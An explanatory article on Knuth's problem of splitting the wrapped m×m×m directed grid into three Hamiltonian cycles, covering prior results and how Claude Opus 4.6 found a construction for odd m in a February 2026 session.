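# Knuth's problem of splitting a three-dimensional modular digraph into three Hamiltonian cycles

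## The problem and how a proposed solution is tested

Knuth's problem is a question in graph theory, the study of networks of points and connections. It concerns a cubical grid of m × m × m points, with one-way arrows that run along the three axes and wrap round at the edges. The task is to find a general method, for every m greater than 2, of dividing all the arrows among three closed tours that each visit every point exactly once. Donald Knuth, the Stanford computer scientist who writes *The Art of Computer Programming*, came upon the question while drafting a chapter on such tours. *Claude's Cycles* (Knuth, 2026) set out the problem and a rule for odd m that Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6 had just found. Other people and AI systems settled even m in March 2026.

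### The digraph and its tours

Arithmetic modulo m uses only the numbers 0, 1, …, m−1. Counting past m−1 leads back to 0, just as the hours on a clock start again after 12. So 2 + 1 is 0 modulo 3, and 4 + 3 is 2 modulo 5. Subtraction wraps the other way, so 0 − 1 is m−1, which is why mathematicians often write −1 for m−1.

The digraph's vertices are the m³ triples (i, j, k) of integers from 0 to m − 1. From each triple, three arrows lead to the triples obtained by raising i, j or k by 1 modulo m. Knuth calls raising a coordinate this way a "bump". For example, when m = 3, the arrows from (0, 2, 1) lead to (1, 2, 1), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 2). In the second of these, j has wrapped from 2 to 0. There are 3m³ arrows in total, so the digraph for m = 3 has 27 triples and 81 arrows.

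Graph theorists call the points vertices, the arrows arcs, and a network of vertices and arcs a digraph, short for directed graph. In this digraph three arcs also arrive at every vertex. The arcs into (0, 2, 1), for example, come from (2, 2, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 2, 0). No vertex lies at a corner or an edge, because of the wrapping. The shape is therefore a three-dimensional torus rather than a cube, as *Notes on Knuth's Hamiltonian Cycles Paper* (2026) points out. A three-dimensional torus is the analogue of the doughnut surface made by joining opposite sides of a square.

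A directed Hamiltonian cycle is a closed route along arcs that visits every vertex exactly once. It is named after the Irish mathematician William Rowan Hamilton, who in the 1850s devised a game about such routes on the corners of a dodecahedron. The idea is much older, and *Hamiltonian Paths and Cycles* (Knuth, 2025), the draft chapter behind the problem, traces closed knight's tours of the chessboard back to the ninth century.

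Here is a directed Hamiltonian cycle for m = 3, one of several that Knuth prints. It runs along each row from left to right, then continues at the start of the next row. It returns to (0, 0, 0) from the end of the last row.

| i+j+k = 0 modulo 3 | i+j+k = 1 modulo 3 | i+j+k = 2 modulo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |
| (0, 1, 2) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 2, 0) |
| (0, 2, 1) | (1, 2, 1) | (1, 0, 1) |
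| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 2) | (1, 2, 2) |
| (1, 0, 2) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| (1, 2, 0) | (2, 2, 0) | (2, 2, 1) |
| (2, 0, 1) | (2, 0, 2) | (2, 0, 0) |
| (2, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 1) | (2, 1, 2) |
| (2, 2, 2) | (0, 2, 2) | (0, 0, 2) |

The tour visits all 27 vertices, and each step increases one coordinate by 1 modulo 3. It uses 27 of the 81 arcs, leaving two arcs out of every vertex and two into it. A solution must split the remaining 54 arcs into two more tours of the same kind. A division of all the arcs into three directed Hamiltonian cycles is called a decomposition. In general, each tour has m³ arcs, so three tours that share no arcs use all 3m³.

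Google DeepMind's *Claude's Cycles*, a version of the problem for the proof checker Lean, states the same definition using permutations. A permutation of the vertices sends each vertex to a vertex, with no two sent to the same one. A decomposition is a set of three permutations, each a single cycle through all the vertices, such that every arc belongs to exactly one of them.

### Direction rules

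A decomposition can be described by stating which arc each of the three cycles takes out of every vertex. We number the cycles 0, 1 and 2, and we number the coordinates i, j and k the same way, in that order. The three cycles must leave a vertex by different arcs, so their directions are 0, 1 and 2 in some order. For instance, the permutation 210 means that cycle 0 bumps k, cycle 1 bumps j and cycle 2 bumps i. A direction rule assigns one of the six permutations 012, 021, 102, 120, 201 and 210 to every vertex.

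Every direction rule assigns each arc to exactly one of the three "cycles", but these may not be actual cycles, because two arcs assigned to the same one may lead to the same vertex. For example, if cycle 0 bumps i at (2, 2, 1) and bumps j at (0, 1, 1), both arcs lead to (0, 2, 1). The 27 arcs of cycle 0 then have at most 26 different destinations, so cycle 0 misses at least one vertex.

Even without collisions, the arcs may close up too soon. Under the simplest rule, 012 at every vertex, cycle 0 always bumps i. For m = 3 it runs (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (2, 0, 0) and back to (0, 0, 0), after three steps instead of 27. For general m the loop closes after m steps, because i returns to its starting value while j and k stay fixed. There is one such loop for each of the m² choices of j and k. Cycle 1 does the same with j and cycle 2 with k, so the rule gives m² loops of length m in each direction.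 Park (2026), in *Hamilton decompositions of the directed 3-torus*, calls this the canonical coloring and uses it as a starting point for better rules.

Each of the m³ vertices can independently be assigned any of six permutations, so there are 6^(m³) possible direction rules. For m = 3 this is 6^27, or about 10^21. *Notes on Knuth's Hamiltonian Cycles Paper* correctly gives the count as (3!)^(m³). Some popular accounts, including a set of slides on *Claude's Cycles* from March 2026, give 3^(m³), which counts only the ways to choose one outgoing arc at every vertex for a single cycle. Once cycle 0 has its arc at a vertex, the other two cycles can share the remaining two arcs in two ways, so each vertex has six options instead of three. For m = 3, the smaller count is too low by a factor of 2^27, about 134 million.

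For m = 4 there are 6^64 rules, close to 10^50, which is too many to check one by one. A clever program can find a decomposition without checking most of them, but that decomposition is for a single value of m, and Knuth asked for a general construction.

Checking a proposed rule is far easier than finding one, at least for a single m. A computer starts at (0, 0, 0), follows the arcs of cycle 0 and counts the steps until it returns. If the first return comes after exactly m³ steps, cycle 0 is Hamiltonian. The computer then does the same for cycles 1 and 2. For m = 101 this takes a little over three million steps, a trivial amount for a computer. No finite number of these checks can cover every m, so the general case needs a proof.

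### Layers and the return map

The proofs begin with the sum s = i + j + k, taken modulo m, which goes up by 1 whichever coordinate a cycle increments. A layer is the set of all vertices with the same s (Claude called it a "fiber"). Every arc from layer s leads to layer s+1, except that arcs from layer m−1 lead back to layer 0. Each layer contains m² vertices, since i and j can take any values and k must then be s − i − j modulo m.

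Each of the three cycles therefore visits the layers in cyclic order and reaches layer 0 once every m steps. The columns of the table above are the three layers for m = 3. The first column lists the nine vertices of layer 0 in the order the tour reaches them.

The return map of a cycle takes each vertex of layer 0 to the vertex of layer 0 that the cycle reaches m steps later. In the table, it takes (0, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 2), then (0, 1, 2) to (0, 2, 1), and so on down the column. A return map is a single cycle if applying it repeatedly from any vertex of layer 0 visits every vertex of that layer before returning to the start. The test is that a cycle is Hamiltonian exactly when its return map is a single cycle on the m² vertices of layer 0.

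One direction is immediate. A Hamiltonian cycle visits every vertex once, including the m² vertices of layer 0. The return map sends each of these m² vertices to the next one along the cycle, so it is itself a single cycle.

Conversely, suppose the return map is a single cycle, and follow the arcs from a vertex v in layer 0. The walk is in layer 0 only after a multiple of m steps, and it takes m² applications of the return map to get back to v, so the first return to v comes after m² × m = m³ steps. The walk visits no other vertex twice before then. Since the rule leads from each vertex to only one next vertex, a repeated vertex would put the walk in a loop of fewer than m³ steps. The walk does get back to v, so v would lie on that loop, and the walk would have returned to v in fewer than m³ steps, a contradiction. The m³ steps therefore pass through m³ different vertices, which are all the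 vertices in the digraph.

Park proves a slightly more general statement, useful for diagnosing failures. If a cycle has no collisions, its loops correspond one to one to the loops of its return map, and each is m times as long as its counterpart in the return map. Under the rule 012 everywhere, for example, the return map sends every vertex of layer 0 to itself. It therefore has m² loops of length 1, which correspond to the m² loops of length m in the digraph found above.

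For m = 101, the return map acts on 10,201 vertices, while the full cycle has 1,030,301. More importantly, the return map often has a short formula that is the same for every m.

### The clock-and-carry criterion

Two coordinates are enough to name a vertex of layer 0, because the third follows from them. Call the two x and y. Many of the return maps in this subject then have the form

(x, y) → (x + a(y), y + d),

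where d is a fixed number and a(y) is an amount that depends on y alone. Park compares such a map to a mileage counter. The coordinate y is the clock, which advances by the same step d every time. The coordinate x collects the carries, as the tens wheel of the counter does when the units wheel has gone round.

Let A be the total a(0) + a(1) + … + a(m−1). The clock-and-carry criterion, which Park stated in this form in March 2026, is that the map is a single cycle on all m² pairs exactly when d and A both share no factor with m. (A common factor means one greater than 1, and 0 shares the factor m with m.)

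The proof needs the fact that repeatedly adding a fixed number d modulo m first returns to the starting value after m/g additions, where g is the greatest common divisor of d and m. For example, starting from 0, adding 2 modulo 5 gives 0, 2, 4, 1, 3, 0, which reaches every value modulo 5. Adding 2 modulo 6 gives 0, 2, 4, 0, which never reaches the odd numbers.

Suppose first that d shares a factor with m. Then the clock y never takes some of its values, so the map never reaches the pairs with those values and is not a single cycle.

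Now suppose that d and m share no factor. The clock then takes every value once in m applications of the map and returns to its starting value. Over these m applications, x gains each of a(0), a(1), ..., a(m − 1) once, in some order, for a total of A wherever the clock started. So m applications take (x, y) to (x + A, y). A pair can return to itself only when its clock has returned, which happens only after a multiple of m applications. After um applications, x has gained uA, which is first 0 modulo m when u = m/gcd(A, m). Every loop of the map therefore has m²/gcd(A, m) pairs, and the map is a single cycle exactly when gcd(A, m) = 1.

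A direction rule that depends only on the layer can therefore never work, and every successful rule has to make exceptions at particular values of the coordinates. Under a layer-only rule, each return from layer 0 to layer 0 bumps i the same number of times, and likewise j. The amount a(y) is then a constant c, and the total A is m times c, which is 0 modulo m, so the carry condition fails even when the clock condition holds.

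A cycle from *An Alternative Hamiltonian Decomposition of the Three-Dimensional Torus Digraph*, a short paper about odd m, shows the criterion at work. Its instructions are these:

- In layer 0, bump i if j = m−1, and otherwise bump k.
- In layers 1 to m−2, bump j.
- In layer m−1, bump i if j = 0, and otherwise bump k.

Take m = 5 and start from a vertex of layer 0 with coordinates i and j. The first step raises i by 1 if j is 4, and otherwise leaves i and j alone. The next three steps raise j by 3, which modulo 5 is the same as lowering it by 2. The last step raises i by 1 if j has now become 0, which happens when j was 2 at the start. The return map is therefore

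(i, j) → (i + a(j), j − 2),

with a(2) = a(4) = 1 and a(j) = 0 for the other values of j. The clock step is −2 and the total of the carries is 2. Neither shares a factor with 5, so the cycle passes. One can watch it happen: from (0, 0) the map leads to (0, 3), (0, 1), (0, 4), (1, 2) and (2, 0). The clock has gone round once and i has gained 2. Four more rounds take i through 4, 1 and 3 back to 0, after 25 applications in all, and the cycle in the digraph has length 125.

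The same instructions fail for m = 4. There are now two middle layers, which together raise j by 2, and the carries are a(2) = a(3) = 1. The clock step of 2 shares the factor 2 with m. Starting from (0, 0), the return map leads to (0, 2), (1, 0), (1, 2), (2, 0), (2, 2), (3, 0), (3, 2) and back to (0, 0). This loop contains only the eight vertices of layer 0 with even j. The other eight, with odd j, form a second loop. In the full digraph, the supposed tour of 64 vertices is therefore two loops of 32.

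### Which values of m are at stake

The two examples differ only in whether m is odd or even, and the whole problem divides the same way. For m = 2, with 8 vertices and 24 arcs, Jacques Aubert and Bernadette Schneider proved in 1982 that no decomposition exists, so Knuth asked only about m > 2. When m is odd, a clock step of 2 or −2 still reaches every position, and the rule that Claude found in February 2026 works for every odd m from 3 up. The even values from 4 up need a different construction. Park gives a proof for every m ≥ 3, so Google DeepMind's listing of the even case as open is out of date. *Hamilton decompositions of equal-side directed tori* (2026) extends the result to grids of every dimension from two upwards.

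## What was known before 2026

Graph theorists had studied tours on wrapped grids for half a century before Knuth asked his question. They describe such a grid as a Cartesian product of cycles. A directed cycle of length n is a ring of n points with an arrow, or arc, from each point to the next. The Cartesian product of several directed cycles has one vertex for each way of picking one point from every cycle, and each arc moves one of those points to the next in its cycle. Knuth's digraph is the product of three directed cycles of length m.

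In the undirected version of the problem, a tour may cross each connection in either direction. Anton Kotzig proved in 1973 that the product of any two undirected cycles splits into two Hamiltonian cycles, and, as Park recounts, Marsha Foregger extended this to products of several cycles. These theorems settle the undirected version but not Knuth's, because a tour in an undirected grid can go right along one edge and left along another. For m ≥ 3, erasing the arrowheads from a solution of Knuth's problem gives a solution of the undirected one, but an undirected solution cannot in general be turned into a directed one. For example, the undirected 3 × 4 grid splits into two Hamiltonian cycles by Kotzig's theorem, while the directed 3 × 4 grid has no Hamiltonian cycle.

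### Products of two directed cycles

Let n₁ and n₂ be the lengths of two directed cycles, and let d be the greatest common divisor of n₁ and n₂. In *When the Cartesian Product of Directed Cycles is Hamiltonian*, Trotter and Erdös (1978) proved that the cycles' Cartesian product has a directed Hamiltonian cycle exactly when d is the sum of two positive integers d₁ and d₂, with d₁ coprime to n₁ and d₂ coprime to n₂. According to Austin, Gavlas and Witte (2001), a condition of this kind was already implicit in work by Rankin thirty years before Trotter and Erdös, but graph theorists had not noticed it.

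The proof works along a diagonal, one vertex at a time. Suppose a Hamiltonian cycle bumps i at the vertex (i, j), moving to (i+1, j). The only other arc into (i+1, j) comes from (i+1, j−1), by a bump of j. The cycle cannot also use that arc, so it must bump i at (i+1, j−1). The same reasoning applies at (i+2, j−2), and so on along the whole diagonal. The cycle therefore bumps the same coordinate at every vertex on a diagonal.

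There are d diagonals, and each step leads from one diagonal to the next, so the cycle repeats the same pattern of bumps every d steps. Each round of d steps has d₁ bumps of i and d₂ bumps of j. To visit all n₁n₂ vertices, the cycle must first return to its starting point after n₁n₂/d rounds, which is the least common multiple of n₁ and n₂. If d₁ and n₁ have no common factor greater than 1, the coordinate i returns to its starting value only after a multiple of n₁ rounds, and the same holds for j with d₂ and n₂. The cycle therefore takes exactly n₁n₂/d rounds when both conditions hold, and returns too soon when either fails.

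In the 3 × 4 grid, d is 1, so there is only one diagonal and every vertex must increment the same coordinate. The path therefore closes after three or four steps, without visiting all 12 vertices.

When d is 2 or more, a suitable pair d₁, d₂ nearly always exists. The smallest exception that Trotter and Erdös found has lengths 880 and 4368, with d = 16. Both lengths are even, so d₁ and d₂ would have to be odd. Since 880 = 2⁴ · 5 · 11, d₁ cannot be 5, 11 or 15. The remaining choices for d₁ are 1, 3, 7, 9 and 13, which give d₂ = 15, 13, 9, 7 and 3. Each of these values of d₂ shares a factor with 4368 = 2⁴ · 3 · 7 · 13. The product of the two cycles has 3,843,840 vertices. In *Non-Hamiltonian Cartesian products of two even dicycles*, Noguchi and Zamfirescu proved that every product of two even directed cycles with fewer vertices has a suitable pair, which they call "rather astonishing".

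Keating (1985), in *Multiple-Ply Hamiltonian Graphs and Digraphs*, worked out when a product of two directed cycles splits into two Hamiltonian cycles. The condition follows from the diagonal argument. The two Hamiltonian cycles must bump different coordinates at each vertex, so if one makes d₁ bumps of i and d₂ bumps of j in each round, the other makes d₂ bumps of i and d₁ bumps of j. Both are Hamiltonian exactly when d₁ and d₂ each share no factor greater than 1 with the length of either directed cycle.

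Splitting a grid into two Hamiltonian cycles is a stricter requirement than having one. In the 3 × 6 grid, where d is 3, a cycle that bumps i twice and j once in each round visits all 18 vertices. The remaining cycle bumps i once and j twice, and it closes after 9 steps. The only other way to write 3 as a sum of two positive integers swaps these two cycles, so the 3 × 6 grid has a Hamiltonian cycle but can't be split into two.

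### The square grid, for every m

The difficulty disappears when both lengths equal m, because then d = m, and d₂ = m − d₁ has the same common factors with m as d₁ has. The arcs left over from any Hamiltonian cycle on the m × m grid therefore form a second Hamiltonian cycle.

The simplest choice is d₁ = m−1 and d₂ = 1, which gives this rule, with sums taken modulo m:

- One cycle bumps j when i+j = m−1, and otherwise bumps i.
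- The other cycle bumps i when i+j = m−1, and otherwise bumps j.

For m = 3, the first rule gives the cycle that passes through (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0), (2, 1), (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 2) and (0, 2), then returns to (0, 0). Swapping the two coordinates of each vertex gives the other cycle.

The construction works for every m. In m steps from a vertex on the diagonal i+j = 0, the tour raises i by m−1, which is the same as lowering it by 1 modulo m, and raises j by 1, so it moves one place along the diagonal. The diagonal has m vertices, so the tour returns to its start after m rounds of m steps, having visited all m² vertices. In two dimensions the construction works even for m = 2, where the digraph is a square with arrows both ways along each side and the two cycles run round it in opposite directions.

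### What changes in three dimensions

This recipe does not work in three dimensions with a direction rule that depends only on the layer s, because the clock-and-carry criterion excludes such a rule. The return map would add the same amounts a to i and b to j at each of the m × m vertices in layer 0. After m applications it would have added ma and mb, which are both 0 modulo m, so every loop of the return map has at most m vertices. That was enough on the square grid, where a diagonal has only m vertices, but here a layer has m². Each application of the return map takes m steps, so a cycle has at most m² of the m³ vertices, or 9 of 27 for m = 3.

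In three dimensions, a cycle no longer has to make the same choice along a whole diagonal. Each vertex has three incoming arcs, and if a cycle enters by one of them, the vertices at the start of the other two each lose one option and keep two. This allows rules with exceptions, but it leaves no short list of candidates to check with a test like that of Trotter and Erdös.

A single Hamiltonian cycle is easy to write down. Knuth identifies one as the classical modular m-ary Gray code. A Gray code lists all strings of a given length so that neighbouring strings differ in one digit, and in the modular kind that digit always goes up by 1 modulo m. Here the cycle bumps i m−1 times and then bumps j. It does this m−1 times, bumps i another m−1 times, and then bumps k. By then it has visited every vertex with the starting value of k, and it repeats the pattern for each of the other values.

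Starting from (0, 0, 0), the Gray code bumps i unless s = m−1. When s = m−1, it bumps k if i = 0 and j otherwise. The criterion from the previous section confirms that this rule gives a single cycle. Each return to layer 0 lowers i by 1, so i is the clock. Over m returns, j gains 1 each time except when i started at 1, so the carries add up to m−1. Both −1 and m−1 are coprime to m, whether m is odd or even.

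In 1985, Curran and Witte proved that the product of any three or more directed cycles, each of length at least 2, has a directed Hamiltonian cycle. The product of only two directed cycles may not have one. For example, lengths 3 and 4 give a product with no directed Hamiltonian cycle, but adding a third cycle of length 5 gives a product that has one.

Some close relatives of these grids have three kinds of step but no Hamiltonian cycle. Morris (2013), in *On Cayley digraphs that do not have hamiltonian paths*, lists examples due to Locke and Witte. In the smallest member of one family, the vertices are the twelve hours of a clock, with arcs from each hour to the hours 6, 8 and 9 places ahead. Every hour can be reached from every other, but no closed tour visits each hour exactly once.

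### Two tours and a remainder

Knuth needed three Hamiltonian cycles that together use every arc. Older theorems supply two of the three for every m.

As above, the m × m grid of pairs (i, j) splits into two Hamiltonian cycles of length m²; H usually bumps i, and H′ usually bumps j. The arcs of H, copied into every plane of constant k, and all the arcs that bump k together form the product of a directed cycle of length m² and one of length m. The greatest common divisor of these lengths is m, and m−1 and 1 are coprime to both lengths. By Keating's condition, the product splits into two Hamiltonian cycles, each of which visits all m³ vertices.

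The arcs left over are the copies of H′. They never change k, so they form m separate loops of length m², one in each plane. Written as a direction rule, the result is this:

| | i+j ≠ m−1 | i+j = m−1 |
|---|---|---|
| s ≠ m−1 | 021 | 120 |
| s = m−1 | 201 | 210 |

Cycles 0 and 1 are Hamiltonian, but cycle 2 consists of separate loops, three of 9 vertices each when m = 3. To complete the decomposition, one must exchange arcs among the three cycles so that the loops of cycle 2 join into one, while keeping cycles 0 and 1 Hamiltonian. The theorems on pairs of cycles do not show how to do this, or whether it is possible for a given m.

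Zbigniew Bogdanowicz, whose work Park also surveys, studied how to divide a product of directed cycles into directed cycles of equal length. The shortest cycles, of length m, come from increasing the same coordinate by 1 at every step. In Knuth's problem, the cycles must have the longest possible length, m³.

Darijani, Miraftab and Morris (2025), in *Arc-disjoint hamiltonian paths in Cartesian products of directed cycles*, looked for two Hamiltonian paths with no arc in common, which is less than a splitting requires. A Hamiltonian path visits every vertex once but need not return to its starting vertex. They proved that the product of any two directed cycles has two such paths, which answered a question Joseph Gallian asked in 1985, and they proved the same for four or more cycles. Some products of three cycles remained open until May 2026, when Park (2026), in *Two Arc-Disjoint Hamiltonian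 Paths in Finite Two-Generated Abelian Cayley Digraphs*, settled them.

The open cases did not include Knuth's grid. When the three lengths are equal, deleting one arc from each of cycles 0 and 1 in the table immediately gives the two paths. The result on paths is therefore weaker than a decomposition, and Knuth, who learned of the 2025 paper only when a correspondent found it in March 2026, noted that it does not solve his problem.

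### Why m = 2 is impossible

For m = 2, adding 1 to a coordinate switches it between 0 and 1, so the digraph is a cube with an arc in each direction along every edge. Aubert and Schneider showed in 1982 that these arcs cannot be split into three directed Hamiltonian cycles, a result that has a short proof.

Suppose there were such a splitting. Each cycle has eight steps. It must switch every coordinate at least once to reach all the corners, and an even number of times to return to its start. Three positive even numbers that add up to 8 can only be 4, 2 and 2, in some order, so each cycle switches one coordinate four times and the other two twice each. The cube has eight arcs for each coordinate, and the three cycles must use all of them, so each cycle must switch a different coordinate four times.

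The cycle that switches j four times cannot do so twice in a row, since that would return it to the corner it had just left. Every second step therefore switches j. The other four steps are two switches of i and two of k, which must alternate because the sequence j, i, j, i would close a loop after four steps. The order is thus j, i, j, k, j, i, j, k.

Between its two switches of i, this cycle switches j twice and k once. It therefore switches i at the same value of j both times, once with k = 0 and once with k = 1. Similarly, the cycle that favours k switches i at the same value of k both times.

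Four edges of the cube run in the i direction, one for each choice of j and k. Of these, the cycle that favours j uses only those with one particular j, and the cycle that favours k uses only those with one particular k. Neither cycle uses the edge with the other value of j and the other value of k, so both of its arcs would have to belong to the cycle that favours i. That cycle would then close after two steps, which is a contradiction.

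For m = 2, the table in the previous subsection still gives two Hamiltonian cycles, but no rearrangement gives all three. The proof of this does not apply to larger m, because each edge carries an arc in only one direction, and a cycle can bump the same coordinate twice in a row without returning to the vertex it just left.

### Knuth's exercise

The question comes from Pre-Fascicle 8a, one of several draft chapters that Knuth keeps online for later parts of Volume 4C of *The Art of Computer Programming*. In *Recent News*, Knuth (2026) describes these drafts as "comparatively raw copy" for courageous readers. He had found a decomposition for m = 3 and asked for a generalization in the answer to one of the exercises.

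Knuth's friend Filip Stappers found decompositions by computer for every m from 4 to 16. The largest of these digraphs has 4,096 vertices and 12,288 arcs.

According to Knuth, the results made it "highly likely" that decompositions exist for every m above 2. They were good evidence, particularly because they included seven even values of m and showed no sign that the obstruction at m = 2 would recur. But they were not a proof, and the 880 × 4368 grid shows that a pattern in this subject can hold in many cases before it breaks.

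At the end of February 2026, Knuth wrote that he had been working on the question for "several weeks". The theory of Hamiltonian cycles in directed products was decades old by then, but this question was not famous and had only recently arisen in a draft textbook. Solutions were known for fourteen values of m, but there was no general construction.

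## The session of February 2026: what Stappers asked and what Claude did

Knuth dated his note 28 February 2026 and wrote that he had learned of the solution "yesterday", so Filip Stappers must have run the session with Claude on or shortly before 27 February. Knuth correctly described the model, Claude Opus 4.6, as three weeks old. Anthropic released it on 5 February, and Shipper (2026) reviewed it that day in *GPT-5.3 Codex vs. Opus 4.6*. Press accounts that date the solution to March refer to its publication. The programmer Willison (2026), for instance, quoted the opening of the note on 3 March.

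Almost everything known about the session comes from this note, which Knuth based on Claude's written log and on what Stappers told him. The account already appears in Knuth's revision of 2 March, in the same words as in later versions, so it predates the solutions for even m. The note summarizes the session. Claude numbered its attempts, which it called explorations, from 1 to 31, and Knuth discusses 15 of them by number. He links to the full record of a later session with another model, but not to a transcript of this one, so outsiders can't check what Stappers typed between explorations or what Claude tried in the ones Knuth skips.

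### What Stappers supplied

Stappers gave Claude the problem in Knuth's exact wording, which defines the vertices and the three arcs out of each. The task is to find "a general decomposition of the arcs into three directed m³-cycles" for all m > 2. The wording contains no request for a proof, no hint about method, and no suggestion to treat odd and even m separately.

Stappers also told Claude to write each experiment as a small Python program and to update a file called plan.md immediately after every run. The instruction ended, "Do not start the next exploration until the previous one is documented here." Knuth calls this "guidance/coaching", and none of the coaching he reports concerns the mathematics.

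### Simple formulas and serpentines (explorations 1 to 5)

Claude first restated the problem as a search for a direction rule. It then tried a smaller family of rules, in which the three cycles always keep the same cyclic order. At a vertex v, cycle c bumps coordinate c + g(v) modulo 3, so a single function g determines the whole rule, and only the permutations 012, 120 and 201 occur. Claude tested linear functions, in which g is a sum of fixed multiples of i, j and k, and some quadratic ones, but none worked.

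The linear functions fail for m = 3 because bumping a given coordinate always changes a linear g by the same amount modulo 3. The coordinate that a cycle bumps next therefore depends only on the one it has just bumped, so the bumps soon settle into a repeating pattern of at most three steps. Three repetitions of any such pattern return all three coordinates to their earlier values, so the route closes within nine steps instead of 27.

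In exploration 2, Claude tried a depth-first search for m = 3. Such a search fills in the rule one vertex at a time, and when it reaches a dead end, it backs up and changes its most recent choice. Because there are 6^27 possible rules, the search needs pruning, which means recognising early that a partial rule cannot be completed. Claude recorded that the search was "too slow without good pruning".

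Next Claude turned to the two-dimensional case and found the division of the m × m grid into two Hamiltonian cycles described in the previous section. It called the pattern a "serpentine". Knuth was impressed that Claude had recognised the grid as a Cayley digraph, one whose vertices form a group and whose arcs each add one of a few fixed elements. He also noticed that Claude wrote the pattern for general m while claiming it only for m = 3.

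In exploration 4 Claude built a three-dimensional serpentine, which is the modular Gray code. It misplaced a bracket when writing the pattern down, so its formula, read literally, describes only 2m² − m steps, or 15 of the required 27 for m = 3. Knuth treats this as a typographic error. Claude then removed the Gray code's arcs and looked for two more cycles in the remainder. It noted a "rigid structure making decomposition difficult". In exploration 5 it found some cycles there, but they did not lead to a solution.

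The remainder cannot be split into two Hamiltonian cycles for any m. The Gray code bumps i everywhere except in layer m−1, so the only remaining arcs that bump i are the m² that leave that layer. Each of the other two cycles must use some of these arcs, because a cycle that never bumps i never changes i, but the arcs cannot be divided between the two cycles.

To see this, suppose one cycle bumps i at a vertex v of layer m−1. The vertex it reaches has one other remaining incoming arc, from some vertex u. The cycle cannot use that arc too, so it must leave u by the other remaining arc, which bumps i. The same reasoning leads from u to a third vertex, and so on. Each step raises i by 1, and lowers j by 1 only when i wraps round to 0. By the clock-and-carry criterion, the chain passes through all m² vertices of the layer. One cycle therefore takes every remaining arc that bumps i, and the other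 takes none.

### Layers and computer search (explorations 15 to 25)

Knuth describes the next nine explorations only briefly. In some of them, Claude looked at the choices at vertices where i + j + k = m−1 and found nothing promising.

In exploration 15, Claude introduced layers, which it called "fibers", and identified each vertex in a layer by i and j alone. Bumping i moves the pair (i, j) by (1, 0), bumping j moves it by (0, 1), and bumping k leaves it unchanged. The task became to assign these three moves to the three cycles at every position in every layer. Claude first let the assignment depend on s alone, which cannot work. A random local search, which repeatedly makes small changes to a candidate, then found solutions for m = 3, but no general pattern emerged.

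By exploration 18 Claude had turned the layered description into a program. An exhaustive backtracking search for m = 3, a method that had been too slow in exploration 2, found a decomposition in a tenth of a second after examining only 10,932 nodes, or partial solutions. Knuth does not describe the pruning, but the layers offer an obvious method. Two arcs can collide only if they leave the same layer, so a program can test each layer of nine vertices separately and reject a faulty one before filling in the others.

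In this solution, all nine vertices of layer 0 had the same permutation. Claude found a similar uniform layer for m = 4 in exploration 20, this time by simulated annealing. This method starts from a random candidate and changes it a little at a time, guided by a score such as the number of surplus loops. It keeps changes that improve the score, but sometimes also accepts one that worsens it, so that it can escape from candidates that no single change can improve. It accepts worse changes less often as the search goes on.

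In exploration 21 Claude reused the two-dimensional serpentine, applying it to the pair (i, j) to move from layer to layer. Using one permutation throughout layer 0 and a version of this serpentine in all the other layers looked promising, but only for odd m.

Knuth gives no reason for the restriction, but counting suggests one. Suppose that in each layer one cycle bumps k everywhere while the other two follow the serpentine and its complement. If a cycle bumps k in n of the m layers, then i + j rises by m − n on each return to layer 0. For the cycle to reach every value of i + j, n must share no factor with m. The three values of n add up to m, since exactly one cycle bumps k in each layer. When m is even, all three values would have to be odd, so their sum could not be m. When m is odd, the values 1, 1 and m−2 all qualify.

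Claude then tried simulated annealing (SA) "at scale". In exploration 24 it reported solutions for m = 4, 6 and 8. Stappers had already found solutions for these values by computer, and Claude saw no way to generalise its own. After exploration 25 it wrote: "SA can find solutions but cannot give a general construction. Need pure math."

### A near miss (explorations 27 to 29)

Later, Claude told itself "don't think in fibers, think directly about what makes a Hamiltonian cycle". In exploration 27 it took the Gray code as cycle 0 and obtained cycles 1 and 2 by rotating the roles of the three coordinates. All three were Hamiltonian for every m from 3 to 9. This holds for every m, because the Gray code is always Hamiltonian and relabelling the coordinates does not change a cycle's length.

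The difficulty was that the three cycles sometimes claimed the same arc. Outside layer m−1 they never do, since cycle 0 bumps i, cycle 1 bumps j and cycle 2 bumps k. In layer m−1 the Gray code's rule and its two rotations are:

| Cycle | Usual bump in layer m−1 | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | j | k, if i = 0 |
| 1 | k | i, if j = 0 |
| 2 | i | j, if k = 0 |

The three choices differ as long as no coordinate is 0. But at (0, 1, 1) with m = 3, cycles 0 and 1 both bump k, and no cycle bumps j. A similar conflict occurs at every vertex of the layer with a coordinate equal to 0. The layer contains m vertices with i = 0, m with j = 0 and m with k = 0. Three vertices appear in two of these groups, so there are 3m − 3 conflicts, which agrees with Claude's count of 3(m−1). For m = 9, only 24 of the 729 vertices have conflicts.

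All three cycles would have had to change to turn this into a solution, even though it looks close to one. As shown above, no decomposition contains the Gray code or any of its rotated copies.

In exploration 29 Claude ruled out a broader set of possibilities. It wrote in its log that the result "kills" the whole approach of making exceptions in a single layer and deriving the cycles from one another by rotation. It concluded that the rule had to treat the vertices (i, j, k), (j, k, i) and (k, i, j) differently, rather than as rotated copies of one another. Knuth reports this conclusion without the proof.

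### From one solution to a program (explorations 30 and 31)

Claude then returned to layers and to a solution that simulated annealing had produced in exploration 20. This solution was evidently for m = 3, since Knuth mentions only layers 0, 1 and 2. Claude found that the choice of permutation in each layer depended on a single coordinate, which was j in layer 0 and i in layers 1 and 2.

This made the solution much simpler to describe. A rule for m = 3 normally needs 27 entries, one for each vertex. If one coordinate determines the choice in each layer, nine entries are enough, three per layer. The rule Claude found in exploration 31 needs only six, two per layer, because in each layer one value of the deciding coordinate has its own permutation and the other values share another. In layer 0, for example, the exceptional value is j = m−1.

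Extending such a pattern to larger m involves some guesswork. When m = 3, 2 is also m−1, and 1 is the only value between the two ends. A solution for m = 3 therefore doesn't show whether an exception at 2 should stay at 2 or move to m−1. In Claude's rule, layer 0 stays first, layer m−1 takes the place of layer 2, and all the layers in between follow the same instructions. The exceptional coordinate values are also 0 or m−1, so the same six entries apply for every m. Knuth doesn't record how Claude made these choices, only that the observation in exploration 30 led to the construction in exploration 31.

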